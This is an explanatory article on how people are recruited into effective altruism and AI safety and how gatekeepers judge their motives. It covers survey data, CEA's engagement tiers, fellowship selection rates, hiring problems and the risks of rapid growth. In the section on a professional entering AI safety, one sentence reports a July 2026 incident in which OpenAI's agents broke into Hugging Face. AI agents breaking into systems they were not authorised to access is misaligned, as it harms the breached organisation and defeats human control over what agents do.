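# Bringing newcomers into the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and judging their motives

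## What are these communities, and why do newcomers raise a question of trust?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then act on their conclusions. The AI safety field, which overlaps with EA but is not part of it, consists of people and organisations working to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both put a good deal of effort into recruitment by running courses and conferences, supporting student groups, and advising strangers on their careers. This work is usually called community building in EA and field-building in AI safety. Even insiders often find it hard to check what the work of either community achieves, so both rely heavily on trust, and newcomers raise questions about trust that most employers can set aside.

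### Effective altruism and its institutions

The ideas come from moral philosophy. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to people in need. William MacAskill added in "Doing Good Better" that donors should compare charities by their results. Members still name these two authors more than any others as their first introduction to EA.

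The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences, its online forum, its courses and much of the support for local groups. It describes the project as working out how to do the most good with one's time and money. Members have reached different answers. Some work on health in poor countries, and others on farm animals, pandemics or AI. CEA's own list of the movement's successes includes $100 million in new funding against lead poisoning and campaigns that freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages.

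CEA is small for the role it plays. It began 2024 with 34 staff and spent about $21.8 million on operations in 2025. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, calls that role "stewardship" rather than ownership, meaning that CEA does not claim to make decisions everyone else must follow. Funding is more concentrated than authority. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds much of EA, including CEA, and CEA describes such dependence on one funder as a huge risk to the community.

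### The AI safety field, and where the two meet

Some people in AI safety do technical research, such as working out what happens inside a model (interpretability) or testing models for dangerous abilities. Others work on law, policy and public advocacy. People in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, universities, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest. Other organisations help newcomers enter the field. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses, MATS pairs junior researchers with mentors, and Kairos supports university groups.

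The best single account of this recruiting layer is *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that has long been one of the main routes into EA and now concentrates on AI. The organisation is itself a recruiter, so the guide's optimism about recruitment should be read with that in mind. 80,000 Hours is also a good example of the overlap between the two communities, as is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of both EA and AI safety work. People also move between causes. In earlier EA surveys, about 60% of those who prioritised the long-term future, a group much concerned with AI, said they had previously favoured another cause. Still, many AI safety researchers have never been involved in EA, and many EA members have no interest in AI.

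Neither community has a membership list, a fee or an admissions office, so people join by degrees. The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asks respondents to place themselves on a five-step scale, and nobody checks their answers. The lowest step is for people who have heard of EA but do nothing about it. The highest is for those who make heavy use of its principles in choosing a career or giving money, and who may work for an EA organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) instead counts people by what they do, using an "engagement funnel" with stages from first curiosity to a changed career. In AI safety, people usually move from a course to a fellowship to a job or a grant.

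People can enter both communities through a conference ticket, a fellowship, a research grant or a job. Different people decide who gets each of these, and anyone short of time will naturally look at what the applicant has already been accepted for. A mistake in an early decision can therefore influence later ones.

### Growth since 2022

In 2022 EA had more money than it knew how to spend. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become major backers, and their funding and his fame made the community grow fast until FTX collapsed that November. Use of most of CEA's programmes then declined moderately through 2023 and 2024. Disillusionment only partly explains this, because CEA also cut its spending by 24% in 2024 and deliberately put growth aside while it rebuilt its staff. CEA's provisional figures suggest that EA was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before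 the boom.

The recovery dates from 2025. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that the number of people taking part rose by 20 to 25% at every stage of engagement they measured, against a target of 7.5 to 10%, while comparable spending rose by 0.4%. They are CEA staff reporting on CEA's own goals, and they measure use of CEA's programmes rather than the size of EA, so a donor who gives a tenth of her income but uses none of those programmes is not counted. They say they have not estimated how many of these people would have got involved anyway. For 2026 they deliberately set a target below 2025's growth, 10 to 15%, to prepare for faster growth later. They list bad actors, a diluted culture and too few people to support newcomers among the dangers of growing too fast.

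AI safety shows no such dip. According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The later figure comes from a count by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers, 300 of them technical. In September 2025 he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

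He searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations with an estimated 645 workers, 620 of them at organisations still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with an estimated 489. An exponential curve fitted the technical series best, with staff growing by 21% a year. The curve he drew in 2022 had implied only 484 technical workers by 2025.

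The total is unreliable. McAleese counted 25 workers at one Cambridge institute, but a member replied that perhaps a quarter of its staff belonged in the count. McAleese's technical table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other. The total probably omits more people than it wrongly includes. An academic in technical safety objected that many people do such work at institutions that never use the label, and McAleese accepted the point.

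Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on who is included. Mint's 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese had about 105 for the first three combined and no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and even outsiders who report bugs for a reward, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called its estimate too low and declined to offer a better one.

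In spring 2026, people who follow hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable headcount for that year, though there are partial figures. Kairos and the research centre Constellation expect fellowships to train around 2,000 researchers in 2026, along with some 300 people for other kinds of work. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and by 80,000 Hours' account nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety jobs. That is almost McAleese's total for the whole field, so either his total is much too low or BlueDot counts jobs more generously than he does, and quite possibly both are true.

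AI safety papers have also become more common at the three biggest machine-learning conferences, rising from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Yet of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most people now publishing on safety seem to have entered the field without going through the community.

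### How people arrive

In the 2024 EA Survey, the most recent, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of EA from a personal contact, 15.8% had found it through 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% had read about it in a book, an article or a blog post. No other route was as common as these. The mix has changed a great deal since the 2014 survey, when 39% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. By 2024 that share was below 10%. About a quarter of women in the 2024 survey had first heard of EA through someone they knew, compared with 15% of men.

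Rethink Priorities also read 1,196 written answers to see whether anyone in EA had set out to reach each respondent. In 31% of cases someone had, through an advertisement, a student group or a talk. Another 24% of respondents had come across something EA members had made, for instance after searching the web for advice on ethical careers. The remaining 45% had heard of EA in some other way, often from a friend.

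When respondents could tick everything that had mattered for getting involved in EA, as distinct from first hearing of it, 59% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact with people in EA. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% ticked personal contact, against 27% of the less engaged. Personal contact may not be what produces commitment, since people who are already keen go to more events and meet more members. Either way, by the time somebody is deeply involved, other members usually know them, and a gatekeeper can ask those members for their opinions.

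These figures describe people who stayed and filled in a questionnaire. Many found the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers 80,000 Hours' share of first introductions from 15.8% to 11.5%. The organiser of Leaf, a programme for British teenagers, writes in *empirical data on how teenagers hear about ea* that there is good data on active members, but that data on people earlier in their exploration is much harder to get. People who looked into the community and left are even harder to find.

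The evidence for AI safety is thinner. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. But Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, and it surveyed only people who had already joined the field.

### Why motives matter more here than in an ordinary job

A householder can judge a plumber by whether the pipe stops leaking, so the plumber's motives matter little. Much of the work in EA and AI safety can't be judged this way. Research may take years to prove useful or useless. Policy work gives so little feedback that experienced advocates disagree about which of their own efforts helped. 80,000 Hours says field-builders may never fully see the effect of their hard work, and for that reason it ranks sincere dedication above every other trait they need.

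Newcomers can also gain real power quickly. One insider estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, or several million each. For some, it was their first full-time job after university. Funders defend these hires by arguing that experienced outsiders often do not share the mission, whereas a young person who does can learn the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on judging correctly whether the young person shares the mission. Other newcomers gain access to research that could do harm if handled carelessly, such as tests of whether a model can assist a cyberattack.

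The communities are also small. Members hire, fund and recommend people whom they or their friends already know. 80,000 Hours notes that a strong reputation spreads quickly in such a densely connected field, which is presumably true of undeserved reputations too.

Newcomers' motives matter most in roles where nobody can inspect the work. Organisations hire accountants and lawyers from outside the community without much trouble, because other accountants and lawyers can judge their work. Reviewers can likewise judge a conference paper without knowing why its author wrote it.

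It is especially hard to judge motives from results in independent research funded by grants. Suppose a funder pays 100 people for a year each to pursue speculative ideas in AI safety. Ninety are sincere, and ten want a comfortable year or a line on a CV and do as little as they can get away with. Speculative research usually fails, so suppose 70% of the sincere researchers find nothing useful. The funder then receives 63 disappointing reports from sincere researchers and ten from pretenders. Before reading a report, the funder should put the chance that the researcher is pretending at 10%. After reading a disappointing one, the funder should raise that chance only to 10 in 73, or about 14%.

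The funder could ask a senior researcher to go through the notebooks, but senior researchers are in the shortest supply in the field. Monthly calls would catch someone who did nothing, but they would be less likely to catch a capable person who spent the year on whatever would most impress a future employer and described it in the language of AI safety.

If the funder refuses to renew any grant that ends in a disappointing report, it drops all ten pretenders, but also 63 people who did what they had promised. If it renews them all, the pretenders stay. Gatekeepers throughout this subject risk both wrongful admission, which is letting in someone they should have kept out, and wrongful rejection, which is keeping out someone they should have let in. With the same information about applicants, a stricter rule leads to fewer wrongful admissions but more wrongful rejections. Only better information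 can reduce both at once.

The harm from wrongly admitting or rejecting someone depends on the role. An insincere member of a reading group takes up a seat, while an insincere grantmaker can misdirect millions. Wrongful admissions are also easier to notice, because they may in time lead to a missing report, a misspent budget or a scandal. After a wrongful rejection, the person does something else, and those who turned them away never learn what they would have done. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to survey people who never got involved. It also suspects that the most capable people are among the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

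## How does a newcomer get in, step by step?

Two invented newcomers illustrate the most common routes. One is an undergraduate who discovers EA at her university, and the other is a software engineer in his late thirties who wants to leave his job and work on AI safety. Both go through several stages. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and both the newcomer and the people deciding learn something each time.

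### A student joins effective altruism

The student first meets the group at a talk or a stall. Anyone may come, and the organisers learn only that she attended. If she is interested, she applies for the introductory fellowship, typically eight weeks of readings and small-group discussion. There she learns the movement's main arguments and finds out whether she likes the people involved.

Student volunteers usually run the fellowship and decide who gets a place. At least one group has rejected about 60% of its applicants, which assumes that organisers can tell at the outset who will take to EA. Yale EA, a student group, scored its applicants and found that the scores did not predict who later became engaged. But a commenter objected that Yale EA had looked only at the people it admitted. Applicants admitted with low scores have usually impressed the organisers in some other way, which may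 also keep them involved. So scores can fail to predict engagement among admitted applicants and still be a good guide to whom a group should admit. To check this, Yale EA would also have needed to know how engaged the rejected applicants became.

Teaching a newcomer this way is cheap. In a reply to Li and colleagues, James Herbert of EA Netherlands estimated that his group's introductory programme cost about €149 for each of the 87 people who completed it, including targeted adverts. With staff time and an agency's work on public awareness, the cost was about €471 each.

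Most participants drift away when the fellowship ends, and experienced organisers expect this. They focus on the few who stay, mainly through one-to-one talks. The founder of one student group, which grew from one organiser to nine in a year, considers these talks the most important part of bringing people in. An organiser hears each student for only a few minutes in a discussion group, but over coffee he can ask what she made of the readings, what she wants from her life and what puts her off. She can also raise doubts she would not voice in front of the others. He looks for signs of honesty, altruism and careful reasoning. If he finds them, he tells her so and suggests early on that she might help run the group.

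In such a talk the organiser is befriending the student and assessing a candidate at the same time, and the student may notice only the friendliness. The organiser can easily confuse the two. The founder says that the newcomers worth keeping feel like kindred spirits, which is a good reason to befriend people but weak evidence that they are sincere.

Evidence from outside EA suggests that newcomers are more likely to keep taking part when existing members treat them considerately. Pethig, Hoehle, Hui and Lanz found this on a deal-sharing platform, a website where members post bargains for each other, using a natural experiment (a change the researchers did not arrange themselves). Choosing a career is a much bigger commitment than posting a bargain, so the size of the effect may not carry over to EA, though the direction probably does. But nothing suggests that kindness keeps only sincere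 newcomers, since a student who wants a line on her CV will also prefer a friendly group.

The founder's group therefore lets a student who wants to help run it join the board on trial, generally for two months, with her own project and a weekly meeting. By the end, the other organisers know whether she answers messages and finishes what she starts. Either side can end the trial without embarrassment. Applicants must also agree in writing to the group's expectations, because some students join university clubs for their CVs and then do nothing. The group's current president began on trial, and the founder believes she would not otherwise have joined.

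The next step is a conference, where CEA's staff, rather than students, decide whom to admit. CEA encourages the groups it mentors to hold evenings where members fill in their applications together. Most students would start with an EAGx, since EA Global has a higher bar for admission. CEA supported ten EAGx events in 2025. At the conference, the student meets people who do the work she has been reading about, some of whom hire. They form an opinion of her, and may be the first people outside her university to do so.

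A student whose university has no group can take one of CEA's online courses instead. In 2025, 769 people finished one, compared with roughly 935 who finished a fellowship at the groups in CEA's two main support programmes. CEA has also launched a four-day online bootcamp for people who want to change career. Online students learn the same ideas, but no organiser watches them run a project for two months.

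### How CEA counts people at each stage

Li and colleagues sort everyone who uses CEA's programmes into tiers by what they did in a calendar year. The growth figures below come from their counts.

| Tier | What puts someone in it | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Exploring EA | For example, reading three pages of CEA's introductory website, clicking a link in its newsletter or attending a virtual event | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
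| 3. Actively Involved with EA | For example, finishing an introductory fellowship or online course, or attending an EAGx | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 4. Committing to Impact | Mainly attending EA Global, or being a highly engaged member of a group CEA supports | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| 5. Actualizing Impact | Holding a high-impact job this year, after using a CEA programme in the previous three years | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

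Li and colleagues report 25% growth for each of the first three tiers, which is close enough, but the published counts are too coarse to check it properly. If they rounded tier 3 to the nearest thousand, the true growth could be from 12% to 40%.

Some of the percentages they print for single activities do not match the counts beside them. At the universities in CEA's pilot programme, fellowship graduates rose from 113 to 235, which is growth of 108%, not the printed 209%. Highly engaged members at the same universities rose from 36 to 84, or 133%, not the printed 233%. In the larger support programme they rose from about 200 to about 275, or roughly 38%, not the printed 135%. In all three cases the printed figure seems to be the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count, with a plus sign added. EAGx attendance rose from 2,866 to 3,238, which is 13%, not the printed 20%. The tiers count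 people, so these errors need not affect them, but anyone quoting the growth of student groups should use the counts.

Anyone in a higher tier also counts in the lower ones, so the 58,000 include the 10,000. Most of tier 2 were website readers (40,208). The three groups that Li and colleagues list for tier 4 add up to at most about 3,300 people. The other 1,600 or so people in tier 4 presumably count because they hold jobs that put them in tier 5.

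CEA restarts its count every January, so someone who went to EA Global in 2024 but only clicked a newsletter link in 2025 falls from tier 4 to tier 2. Dividing the number of people in one tier by the number in the tier below therefore doesn't give the chance that a newcomer will move up. The totals also don't show how many people are new, which matters in a community that depends on members knowing one another. Tier 4 could have grown by 1,000 because 1,000 people arrived and nobody left, or because 3,000 arrived and 2,000 left.

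Tier 5 comes closest to the results CEA cares about, but it is the hardest to interpret. CEA's staff use public LinkedIn data to judge who has a high-impact job. They lost access in November 2025, so the 20% is an extrapolation from earlier months. People meet the other condition if they have clicked even one newsletter link in the previous three years. An engineer who already worked on AI safety, started reading the newsletter in 2024 and stayed in her job would join the 2025 count. Li and colleagues say that professionals like her, who already had such jobs when they first used a CEA programme, account for about 30% of the tier's growth, or some 135 of the 450 extra people.

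The other 70% moved into new jobs, but Li and colleagues say they do not claim that CEA caused all of these moves. Other organisations advise and train the same people, and some would have changed career anyway. CEA might estimate its effect better by comparing people who narrowly won a place at EA Global with those who narrowly missed one, although the second group could still go to an EAGx. In February 2026 Rory Fenton, who had joined a month earlier to build up CEA's evaluation work, called measuring career changes and donations a top priority and said he was still learning the job.

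The target of 10 to 15% for 2026 means 10% growth in tiers 2 to 5 and 15% in a new tier 1, for people who have only heard of EA. CEA will also add a tier 6 for leaders within EA, but has not fully defined it yet. From 2027, CEA plans to focus on the number of people making significant contributions, on the scale of a career change. Some critics object to judging groups by career placements at all.

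### A professional enters AI safety

Suppose the engineer's interest began with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kairos (2026), many recent applicants to its programmes say that this incident, or the release of a powerful new model, made them take AI risk seriously.

The engineer begins with a course at BlueDot Impact, which takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time alongside his job. BlueDot trained about 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and over 10,000 people have now taken its courses. He learns the main arguments and the names of the organisations, and finds out whether any of it convinces him. BlueDot's staff look out for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers and to the people who run fellowships, according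 to its course page, *Technical AI Safety*.

Next he might try SPAR, a part-time programme run by Kairos in which volunteers work on a mentor's research project for 5 to 20 hours a week. It does not require research experience. Mentors, rather than SPAR's staff, choose participants from the people who applied to their projects. In autumn 2025 one project drew 249 applications and another drew five. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

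Extra applications therefore help, but less than one might expect. The first figure implies a chance of about 9% per application. If those chances were independent, someone with eight applications would get a place about half the time. The real figure is a third, probably because mentors tend to want the same skills and because an applicant's eighth choice suits them less well than their first.

If he wants to do technical research, he will also need machine-learning skills, which ARENA teaches in a stand-alone five-week course at a London office it shares with other AI safety groups. For the course that began in May 2026, ARENA's staff took applications from late February, then set a coding test, held interviews and announced decisions in mid-April. Their two main criteria are technical ability and how likely the applicant is to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. They need the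 second because the same skills would get a graduate hired to make AI more powerful. They screen for this motive partly by advertising in places that mostly reach people who already know the field.

MATS, the most sought-after of these programmes, pays fellows to spend ten to twelve weeks on research with an experienced mentor. It gave its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and a research manager, and has since moved to three cohorts a year. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, about 2,200 people applied for that summer. Language models removed those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against written criteria. Roughly 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

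The scoring puts a career changer at a disadvantage. For applicants in the main research track, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience bore directly on the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. If the engineer, whose research was in an unrelated subject, and a doctoral student in the field both score 8 out of 10 on everything, the student gets 8.0 overall and the engineer gets 6.4. A student in the field with the same technical and soft-skill scores could score as low as 4.8 for research and still tie with him.

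MATS may be right to discount distant experience, but some of its other filters look weaker. An analysis of its past cohorts found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they performed afterwards. This finding is open to the same objection as Yale's result, since nobody saw how the rejected applicants would have performed. Still, based on evidence from three cohorts, the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

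The programmes have become much harder to enter. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a commenter who writes on its behalf in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Pivotal, which runs a similar research fellowship, usually accepts about 3%.

| Programme | Applications | Selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January 2026 | about 370 | 34 | 9% |
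| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | 5% |
| SPAR, latest round | 6,000 | well over 500 | at least 8% |

ARENA's staff report 30 offers for May in one place and 35 people selected in another. The second figure fits better, because 8 people then withdrew and 27 started. SPAR's 6,000 applications were up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says that many of the new applications are poor, but that the number of good ones has also risen.

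The engineer can apply to all of these programmes, so his chance of getting into at least one is higher than any single acceptance rate. Five independent chances of 5% would give him about a 23% chance overall. The programmes look for similar people, so the chances are not independent and his real chance is probably lower. Because people apply to several programmes, adding up the applications would greatly overstate how many people want to enter the field.

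The steps need not come in this order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's May course had already worked or held a fellowship in AI safety, and twelve had a doctorate or were studying for one. The January course suited career changers better, with seven software engineers among its 29 participants.

### What happens to the graduates

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. That is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' figures, which show only about one in seven BlueDot participants in full-time AI safety jobs. BlueDot may be using "impactful" for a wider range of jobs, or counting only those who finish.

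High placement rates are partly due to selection, since a programme that accepts one applicant in twenty will pick people whom employers would also pick. ARENA's staff asked graduates about their job status on the last day of the May course. Six of the 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, and all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which had come about through being at ARENA. These figures leave out any jobs that graduates found later.

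The May graduates did report learning a lot. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. One said that the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to study at all.

Kairos found about 80 former participants from all its programmes in full-time jobs at organisations it considers central to AI safety. It used an AI agent to find them and checked each one by hand, and it thinks the count is conservative. Kairos also believes its most promising participants now start contributing within 5 to 9 months, rather than the 1 to 3 years it once expected, but it bases this on a group it selected itself.

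Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a survey in 2025, 32 said the programme gave them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Respondents could name more than one benefit, and enthusiastic alumni were probably more likely to reply. The CV, contacts and reference help a graduate mainly by making other people more willing to take a chance on them.

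Kairos is now building Talent Commons, a shared database in which training organisations can record what they know about participants and applicants. People must consent to being included, and they can see their own entries, add to them or leave. The engineer would have less to prove at each new application, but a mentor's bad impression of him could also reach more organisations.

### Looking for a job

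Finding a job in AI safety can be hard even for experienced professionals. In 2026 a small research team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, and seven people who lead organisations in it or help them find staff. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while they had families to support.

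Candidates and employers described different shortages. Candidates had heard for years that the field needed people, then found themselves competing with hundreds of others for every post. One organisation received 670 applications for a job running special projects. Other organisations said that posts still stayed open for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to a bad hire. One manager routinely saw at least 20 people in a hiring round who looked ready to advance.

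Some of the caution is justified. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not talk about the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in trial work, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well.

The process can still be slow. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial. Another candidate's final interviewer had not read their earlier submissions. The interviewers roughly estimated the time applicants spend. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, that is 2,000 hours in total, and the person who gets the job accounts for only four of them. Even if nine in ten applications were machine-written and took no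 time, the others would take 200 hours.

Employers may also have trouble judging the engineer's record. Three organisations admitted to the interviewers that they struggled to assess qualifications from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes he had completed and whether he used the right vocabulary. Nine candidates did not know which signals employers valued. A public-health specialist who commented on the interviews had heard several people call former government staff too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety.

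A values question of that kind favours people who have spent time in the community, whatever their reasons for joining. An engineer who cares deeply about the risks but has spent 15 years in a bank's software department will do worse than a recent graduate who has been to three conferences, so their answers don't show which of them is sincere.

Career changers who do not want to do research have had even fewer ways in, because most fellowships select for research ability. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's largest shortage was now of generalists, people who can run programmes and organisations. It has started a residency for them with Constellation, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders.

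Whether newcomers can keep trying depends on money. Three of the 18 had won a career-change grant or a paid fellowship. Others worked unpaid in the evenings, and three who could afford to try knew people who could not. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort. Five had started their own projects outside the established organisations, and three more were considering it.

These interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team on the field's hiring problems, so people with a grievance are probably over-represented, and the team did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. The complaints about silence are easier to believe because they come from several sources. Seven interviewees said that rejected candidates learn little or nothing about why, so they cannot tell whether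 they lacked a skill or applied at a bad time. Employers also get little feedback from candidates. One candidate kept quiet about flaws in a hiring process because the organisation was also a reference and talked regularly with others where they might apply next.

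## Does rapid growth weaken a community's shared aims?

Courses, fellowships and student groups now bring people into both communities faster than they did two years ago. Longtime members worry that such fast growth will change what the communities stand for, even if every newcomer is sincere. Newcomers may learn a cruder version of the ideas, members who disagree may gradually leave, and popularity may attract people who care little about the aims. How serious these risks are depends partly on the ratio of newcomers to experienced members.

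### How fast newcomers outnumber veterans

If a community grows by a proportion g every year while a proportion d of its members leaves, then for every 100 members at the start of a year, 100 × (1 − d) remain at the end, when the total is 100 × (1 + g). The share who have been members for at least a year is therefore r = (1 − d)/(1 + g), and the rest, 1 − r, arrived during the year. After several years of steady growth, the share who have been members for at least three years is r³. These members are the "veterans" in the table, which is based on a guess that 20% of members leave each year.

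| Yearly growth | Arrived in the past year | Veterans | Newcomers per veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 51% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 27% | 38% | 0.7 |
| 25% | 36% | 26% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 47% | 15% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 6% | 9.4 |

Suppose one veteran in ten has time to lead discussion groups of seven newcomers. At 10% growth each leader takes one group a year, and at 25% each takes two. At 50% each takes four or five, and if the community doubles every year, each takes thirteen. Few people with a job can lead thirteen groups, so in practice last year's arrivals would teach this year's. Student groups come close to this even when they aren't growing, because their veterans graduate.

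The result depends heavily on how many people leave. If only 10% leave, growth of 25% means 0.75 newcomers per veteran rather than 1.4. Newcomers also tend to leave sooner than veterans, which keeps the share of veterans higher than the formula gives. The table also assumes that growth has continued for years. A community whose size had been steady before it grew by 25% in one year would have about 0.9 newcomers per veteran. EA is in roughly this position, since its growth of over 20% in 2025 followed two years of decline.

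Rapid growth is a greater concern in AI safety. McAleese estimates that technical staff grow by 21% a year, which would imply about 1.2 newcomers per veteran, but many more people train in the field than get jobs in it. Kairos and Constellation expect fellowships to train roughly 2,000 researchers in 2026, nearly two for every full-time worker McAleese counted in 2025. His count is probably low and many trainees will go elsewhere, but they will still need mentors while they train.

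### Ideas distorted as they are passed on

A shortage of veterans matters only if newcomers need veterans to learn. CEA explains why it thinks they do in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay that compares the spread of EA to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line. EA consists of many connected ideas with qualifications. Someone who hears them through a channel with no room for the qualifications learns something similar but different, and passes that on.

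The essay gives four tests of a channel's fidelity, meaning how accurately it carries ideas: how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it allows, whether people in that setting are inclined to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to listeners' reactions. A political argument on Twitter fails all four, while a long in-person conversation or a conference lasting several days passes them.

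CEA's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. William MacAskill defended it in a 15-page philosophy paper that addressed complications such as who would otherwise have taken the job. When he and others explained it to journalists, newspapers told young people in their headlines to join Wall Street and save the world. The articles reached far more readers than the paper did. CEA concluded that it should rely less on the mass media and more on books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

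Growth makes this worse by lengthening the chain of retellings. If each retelling preserved nine tenths of the original, two would preserve 81% and five would preserve 59%. But ideas pass through such a chain only when people learn from one another rather than from the source. The student in the previous section can read MacAskill's book in her second month, and its text doesn't change as the community grows. Distortion is more likely in what nobody has written down, such as how readily members admit mistakes or how they treat someone who disagrees with them. She can learn these habits only by watching people who already have them.

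Rapid growth could also dilute a community's ideas. CEA gives the example of "high-impact cause", which EA members use for a problem that is large, neglected and solvable, with strong arguments or evidence behind the claim. Over time the phrase might come to mean any problem with some evidence and a plausible remedy, and EA would then differ little from ordinary charity. The essay calls the seriousness of this danger "uncertain", and CEA published no measurement of it. CEA could test for dilution fairly easily by asking people who joined in different years and by different routes to explain the same few ideas, and having judges who did not know the year or route mark the answers.

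The word "safety" could become vaguer in the same way. Most people now publishing on AI safety seem to come from outside the field's established organisations, so they didn't learn the field's aims there. Some may use the word to mean preventing a catastrophe, and others to mean stopping a chatbot from swearing. These differences may be harmless or even useful in a conference paper, but an employer can no longer assume that an applicant with "safety" on her CV shares its aims.

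Publicity can also put off potential supporters. *Models of Community Building*, which summarises the thinking of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), defines "awareness" as how much a person knows about EA's ideas and "inclination" as how favourably they feel towards them. If a careless headline raises awareness but lowers inclination, some people who would have welcomed the full argument will already have rejected it. The summary advised raising both together and concentrating on people who were already highly engaged. CEA's highest growth target for 2026 is for the number of people who have merely heard of EA. That may be a sensible response to having been too little known after FTX, but it fits poorly with the older advice unless CEA also measures what those people think of EA.

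### Moderates leaving first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a process that, unlike dilution, would strengthen a community's beliefs. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), he asked why cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual answer is that someone who has given away his house cannot bear to have been wrong, so he believes more strongly. Yudkowsky suggested that the group might also change because of who leaves. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, when a group suffers a shock, its most sceptical members are likely to leave first, which raises the average conviction of those who remain.

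Suppose 100 members rate their confidence in the group's aims out of ten. Thirty say 4, forty say 7 and thirty say 9, for an average of 6.7. After a scandal, twenty of the thirty doubters leave. The average rises to 7.4, though nobody has changed their mind. In the second stage, people do change their minds, because they have fewer doubters to argue with and the undecided mostly hear one side.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a few anecdotes. One member of a flying-saucer cult walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with a follower came to light, many of her admirers left with him, and those who stayed were reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved sharply to the left. He chose these cases because they fit his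 argument, and critics have since disputed the classic study of the saucer cult.

Evaporative cooling, in which doubters leave and the more committed members remain, can occur without growth. Steady recruitment may counteract it, since undecided newcomers replace the doubters who left. Growth makes it worse only if newcomers drive the doubters out or if recruiters mostly attract people who already agree. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, one member argued on the EA Forum that EA was probably going through evaporative cooling, but the shock in that case was a fraud rather than an influx of newcomers.

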